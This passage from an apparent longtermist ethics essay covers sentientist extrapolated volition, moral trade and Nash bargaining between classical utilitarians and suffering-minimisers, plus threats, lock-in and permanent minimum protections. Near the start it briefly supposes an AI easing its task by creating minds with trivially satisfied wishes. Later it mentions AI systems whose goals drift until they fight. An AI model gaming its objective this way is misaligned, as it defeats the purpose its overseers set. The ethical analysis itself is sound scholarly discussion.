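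Coherent Extrapolated Volition would extrapolate only humans' wishes, so animals and digital minds would depend on how much idealised humans cared about them. Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would include every being that might be sentient. A squirrel cannot reflect on its values, but the AI would model what the squirrel would want if it could. New beings would be included as soon as they existed, so if someone created a billion suffering digital minds, their wish for the suffering to stop would immediately influence what the AI did.

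The AI would not count the wishes of beings that did not yet exist. Otherwise, it could make its task easier by creating huge numbers of minds with wishes that are trivial to satisfy. This rule has a drawback for classical utilitarians, since the happy people who could fill the galaxy would have no say in whether they came to exist. The AI would therefore keep civilisation small and quiet if everyone alive preferred that.

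Suffering-minimisers would worry instead about the happy majority, which makes up 99 per cent of the population in the vast future. If the AI gave each being equal influence, this majority might accept the suffering of the rest in exchange for something it wanted. Supporters expect the wish to escape extreme suffering to be so strong that it would almost always prevail, but this depends on how the AI weighs the strength of wishes against their number. An AI that tried to benefit digital minds could also cause a disaster by mistake, if it created vast numbers of them and failed to notice that they were suffering.

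These proposals lock in values under the probability test if the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes once and then pursues the result forever. Arguably, this lock-in isn't early, because the AI has modelled far more reflection than humans could do in thousands of years. But nobody would have lived through that reflection, and people might be unable to tell whether the AI had modelled it correctly. If the AI instead keeps updating its conclusions, and humans can still correct it, only the procedure is fixed.

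Even then, the designers would have to decide whose wishes count, how to idealise them and how to combine them. The AI could not settle these questions by extrapolation, because it would need the answers before it could begin. A company that extrapolated only its chief executive's wishes would lock in one person's values, however long the AI reflected on them. Including all humans, or all sentient beings, would be much fairer, but whoever made that decision could instead choose to leave them out.

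## Compromise and shared limits as alternatives to winning

People who have some power can bargain for what they care about most by giving up things that matter less to them, rather than hoping that whoever wins will take their wishes into account. If both kinds of utilitarian can get more this way than by fighting for total control, each has a reason to prefer a future in which neither wins outright.

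### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade that becomes possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to poverty charities but thinks animals don't matter morally. She offers to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. He accepts, and both think the deal has made the world better.

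People can trade even when they completely disagree about an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a case closer to the dispute about the long-term future. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create anyone. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, she achieves nothing on either view. Buying bed nets to protect children from malaria would be second-best on both views, but much better than nothing. Two people who held these views would face the same problem. Each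 would do best by funding their own programme whatever the other did, so they would waste their money unless they could make a deal.

### Why a sure compromise can beat a gamble

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies this idea to control of the whole future. In its example, two groups are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will impose its values on everyone. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most habitats. If each group scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each has an expected score of 50.

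But suppose the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They could keep some of every species and add robot animals that don't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as victory, so each group would get 60 for certain.

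The compromise is better than the gamble because each side gets the part of its goal that it values most. If every animal mattered equally to both sides, a guaranteed even split would give each side 50, the same as the gamble.

Both groups would do better under many possible compromises than by fighting, and the Nash bargaining solution is one way to choose among them. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would expect from fighting. In Tomasik's example, if the welfarists get *W*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *W*²/100. So if the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can still get 64.

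| Chance of winning (ecologists, welfarists) | Expected from fighting | Nash solution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 63, 61 | 13, 11 |
| 80%, 20% | 80, 20 | 89, 33 | 9, 13 |

The weaker group gains from the deal in the second row but still gets much less than the stronger one. Tomasik accepts that power determines the terms of such bargains, however unfair this seems. A movement that expects to grow may therefore not want to settle too soon, just as the founders of a start-up may refuse an early offer. But founders who refuse may regret it. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and by 2012 its stock market value was below that.

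The Nash solution stays the same if one side multiplies all its scores by ten, so, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, bargaining doesn't require a common scale for different moral theories. That is a big advantage here, because the two kinds of utilitarian have no agreed way to compare their units of value.

Some people should still prefer the gamble. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such views are rare.

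### What the two camps could offer each other

The vast future described earlier has 10^20 people, with 99 happy lives for every terrible one. Classical utilitarians would prevent a terrible life anyway if this meant losing less than one happy life. Strict suffering-minimisers would ban expansion, which means losing 99 happy lives for every terrible life prevented. A compromise is therefore possible if some other method loses between 1 and 99 happy lives for each terrible life it prevents. Classical utilitarians wouldn't choose that method themselves, but they would lose less by it than by a ban.

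Suppose each camp has an even chance of winning total control. Suppose also that redesigning the civilisation's digital workers would prevent 90 per cent of the terrible lives, but there would be two fewer happy lives for each terrible life prevented.

| Outcome | Score for classical utilitarians | Score for suffering-minimisers | Expected terrible lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarians win | 100 | 0 | 10^18 |
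| Suffering-minimisers win | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| They fight at even odds | 50 | 50 | 5 × 10^17 |
| They expand with redesigned workers | 99 | 90 | 10^17 |

Both camps would do much better under the bargain than by fighting. The suffering-minimisers would have to accept 10^17 terrible lives, and they should refuse if they have more than a 90 per cent chance of imposing a ban. But they are a small minority, so their chance is probably tiny.

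Even a tiny chance of winning could help the suffering-minimisers. If their chance were only half a per cent, the classical utilitarians would reject the full redesign, because it would lower their score by about 0.9 points, while fighting would risk only half a point. They would accept a smaller redesign, and the Nash solution would prevent about a quarter of the terrible lives.

These results depend heavily on how many happy lives must be given up to prevent each terrible one. If that number were 50, and the method could prevent all the terrible lives, the Nash solution at even odds would prevent three quarters of them. The classical utilitarians would score about 62 and the suffering-minimisers 75, so both would still gain, but by much less.

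Nobody knows how much people would have to give up to reduce suffering through compromise. Tomasik imagines a company that trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. After a long political fight, the law allows the algorithm only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. If painless methods work nearly as well for most jobs, a rule like this could prevent most of the suffering without requiring people to give up much. But if pain is unusually good at producing reliable workers, as Sotala and Gloor's discussion of negative emotions suggests it might be, they might have to give up a lot.

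Suffering-minimisers also have something to offer in a compromise. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians don't want to fill the universe with anything in particular, although they would want some computing power to study how to reduce suffering. They could therefore give up their claims to most stars and planets if the new owners agreed to use painless algorithms.

Some suffering-focused people would refuse these deals on principle. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to accept torture in exchange for other people's happiness may be unwilling to sign an agreement that permits any torture. Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they may make concessions in return for another sacred value. A promise to keep looking for ways to prevent the remaining suffering might therefore persuade them more than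 extra galaxies would.

### When two views can share the same resources

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. People can also divide resources by location. If most people would be satisfied with an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way, a minority of total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

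Compromise is harder when both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use each one in a very specific way. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who care about worship but follow different gods. Neither may have much to offer the other, and each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

The same could be true of two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experience should fill the galaxies. A suffering-minimiser mostly wants to keep certain things out, and a civilisation can be full of happiness without them. So a classical utilitarian might get a better deal from a suffering-minimiser than from another classical utilitarian.

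Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two people each own a galaxy and value galaxies equally, even a perfect shared use can at most double what each gets. The classical utilitarians in the table nearly reach this limit, going from 50 to 99.

Larger groups can gain more from a deal if their members have some values in common. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Without a deal, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, it fills a million galaxies, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations.

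Preventing extreme suffering might be a shared good of this kind. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that most people can agree to prevent intense suffering if doing so requires little sacrifice. But everyone would rather leave it to others, and Forethought thinks this problem is surprisingly hard to solve even with unbreakable contracts. It tentatively favours spreading power widely and letting governments tax people for the shared goods they vote for. With fewer than a thousand galaxy owners in the example, nobody would gain by switching.

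People could also agree on the wrong things. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as shared aims that would be bad or worthless. Both camps would oppose sadism, but a pure negative utilitarian would not object to nothingness.

### Threats

A group can also bargain by threatening to make the world worse by someone else's standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could undo the gains from trade. Even if nobody carried them out, people with good values might lose most of their resources to extortion, partly because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

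Threats are worse when people carry them out, especially on views that give bad things extra weight. Suppose a civilisation uses 99 per cent of its resources to create happiness and 1 per cent to carry out threats, and each per cent produces one unit of happiness or suffering. A classical utilitarian would value this future at 98. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness would value it at −1 and prefer an empty universe.

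A small risk of a very bad outcome could change a suffering-minimiser's view of bargaining. Suppose making the deal in the table, rather than fighting, would create some chance of an outcome as bad as the sadistic ruler's galaxy, with 5 × 10^19 terrible lives. Suffering-minimisers should reject the deal if that chance is above about 0.8 per cent, while classical utilitarians should reject it only if the chance is above about 33 per cent.

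Fighting has similar dangers. Vinding thinks the most worrying s-risks may be the ones agents cause deliberately, and that most of these would probably result from conflict or animosity. He therefore wants altruists to be conciliatory, without giving in to aggressive people or abandoning victims of extreme suffering. That seems right, but it does not show that bargaining between many powerful groups would be safe enough.

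Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in much depth. Little public research on threats exists, partly because people fear that spreading it could make threats more likely. They think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

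### Whether a binding bargain is a lock-in

A permanent bargain over the universe could easily be a lock-in under the probability test, since far fewer futures would be likely after the parties signed it. If they signed before much moral reflection, it would be an early lock-in, even though all of them had agreed to it.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up the universe is before anyone sends out the first spacecraft, because bargaining over long distances would be slow. In a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across, messages from the edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and replies would take just as long.

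Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the result can depend on how rich people are when they bargain. People today might be satisfied with a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others, but once they are extremely rich, they may want more galaxies for themselves. A utilitarian who waits for better moral reflection might therefore have to give up more to get the same deal.

The terms of a bargain matter as much as its timing. An agreement that assigns half the galaxies to classical utilitarians can leave them free to change their minds about what to do there, for example if they later become suffering-focused. They would lose that freedom if the agreement required them to fill those galaxies with one particular kind of bliss.

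But even an agreement about shares could permanently exclude anyone who had no share at the start, including animals and digital minds that did not yet exist. The parties could agree to correct a mistake that hurt all of them, but they would have much less reason to correct one that hurt only outsiders.

A bargain may also not last. Tomasik doubts that AI systems which keep learning would preserve their goals for billions of years, so systems in galaxies that rarely communicate could develop different goals and eventually fight. If he is right, lock-in is less likely, but suffering-minimisers could also give up their claims to the stars and later lose the protections they received in return.

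### A permanent minimum

A more modest agreement would fix only a few limits, such as a ban on torture and basic protection for every sentient mind, and leave everything else open. Unlike a rule that expires, these limits would be permanent, so they would lock in part of the future, but much less of it than a complete plan for the galaxies would.

Suffering-minimisers have reason to support such a minimum because they will probably lose any contest for control, and the minimum would protect victims whoever wins. It would also remain in place if a long reflection led most people away from suffering-focused views. Suffering-minimisers would have to accept that milder suffering could continue and that people could expand into space.

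Classical utilitarians can see the minimum as insurance. If it prevented all the terrible lives in the vast future and reduced the number of happy ones by less than about 1 per cent, it would do more good than harm by their standards. Even if enforcing it prevented a tenth of the happy lives, they should still support it provided it removed more than about a 6 per cent chance of the sadistic ruler's galaxy. The minimum could also persuade suffering-focused people to stop opposing expansion.

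The hardest part would be deciding what to protect. If people wrote the rules before they knew which minds could suffer, they might leave out vast numbers of simple digital minds, or protect programs that feel nothing. They could let later generations revise the definition of sentience, but a ruler could then exclude inconvenient victims. A rule that made protections easy to add and hard to remove would suit suffering-minimisers. Classical utilitarians might fear that protections would accumulate until almost any new civilisation was illegal.

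They also have reason to be wary of permanent bans in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that it values little but a minority values greatly. For example, most people might be repulsed by a galaxy of blissful minds with no other interests, and a rule meant to protect the dignity of sentient beings could outlaw it.

In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill warns that even if the whole world at first committed only to minimal moral norms, these could "inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time". He doesn't describe the steps, but some are easy to imagine. An authority that checks every computer for torture could also find out what every group was planning. It might then ban research that would make torture easier to hide, and later ban groups that opposed inspections, since each ban could seem necessary to enforce the original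 norm against torture.

The parties could reduce this danger by giving the inspectors no other powers and dividing the work between rival groups. Tomasik suggests a similar arrangement for agreements between galaxies. If each galaxy contained a balanced mix of factions, the factions could watch each other locally, and nobody would have to send inspectors across millions of light years. The arrangement would fail in any galaxy where one faction eliminated the others.

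A strict suffering-minimiser might accept the risk that a minimal set of rules would grow into a full lock-in, if the lock-in were gentle. A classical utilitarian could lose nearly everything if the growing rules stopped expansion. The two camps might therefore agree on the ban but disagree about how much power to give its enforcers.

### What bargaining requires

People can bargain only if more than one of them has power. Forethought notes that any dictatorship loses the gains from trade between different moral views. A ruler who already controls everything has little reason to compromise with anyone, so whatever leads someone to seek total control also gives them a reason to avoid bargaining.

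Compromise also requires both camps to be represented among the people with power. Suppose one person in a thousand is suffering-focused, and the people with power are a random sample of the population. If ten people hold power, the chance that at least one is suffering-focused is only about 1 per cent. With a thousand, it is about 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is almost certain that at least one is. In reality, people with power are not a random sample, and the victims of suffering would have no vote unless somebody gave them one.

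Finally, a deal requires trust, and Ord distinguishes two kinds. Victoria has to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which is much harder to check. Suffering-minimisers would have the same difficulty with classical utilitarians, who would prevent some suffering without any deal because preventing it would take few resources. The classical utilitarians could gain by pretending otherwise. They might also plan a crueller civilisation so that others would offer concessions to improve it, just as Ord worries that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay them to stop.

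Utilitarians may also be unusually hard to trust. Ord observes that, under most forms of consequentialism, it is wrong to keep a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation. Once the suffering-minimisers had given up their claims to the stars, a strict classical utilitarian would have no further reason to use expensive painless workers. The suffering-minimisers might also break an agreement to allow expansion if they ever got the chance to stop it. People who value keeping promises for its own sake would find it easier to bargain.

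Experience with moral trade so far is not very encouraging. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to let Democrats and Republicans cancel out their political donations and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could trade, which Ord says was presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make moral trade much easier by finding good deals with little effort and making contracts that nobody can break. AGI-enforced treaties are one way to make such contracts, but they would also make bad deals hard to escape.

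The parties would need such a system before either won. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* suggests that everyone may benefit from arranging society so that people don't face one-off choices in which each side does best by betraying the other. A race for permanent control is such a choice, because the winner will never need the loser's cooperation again.
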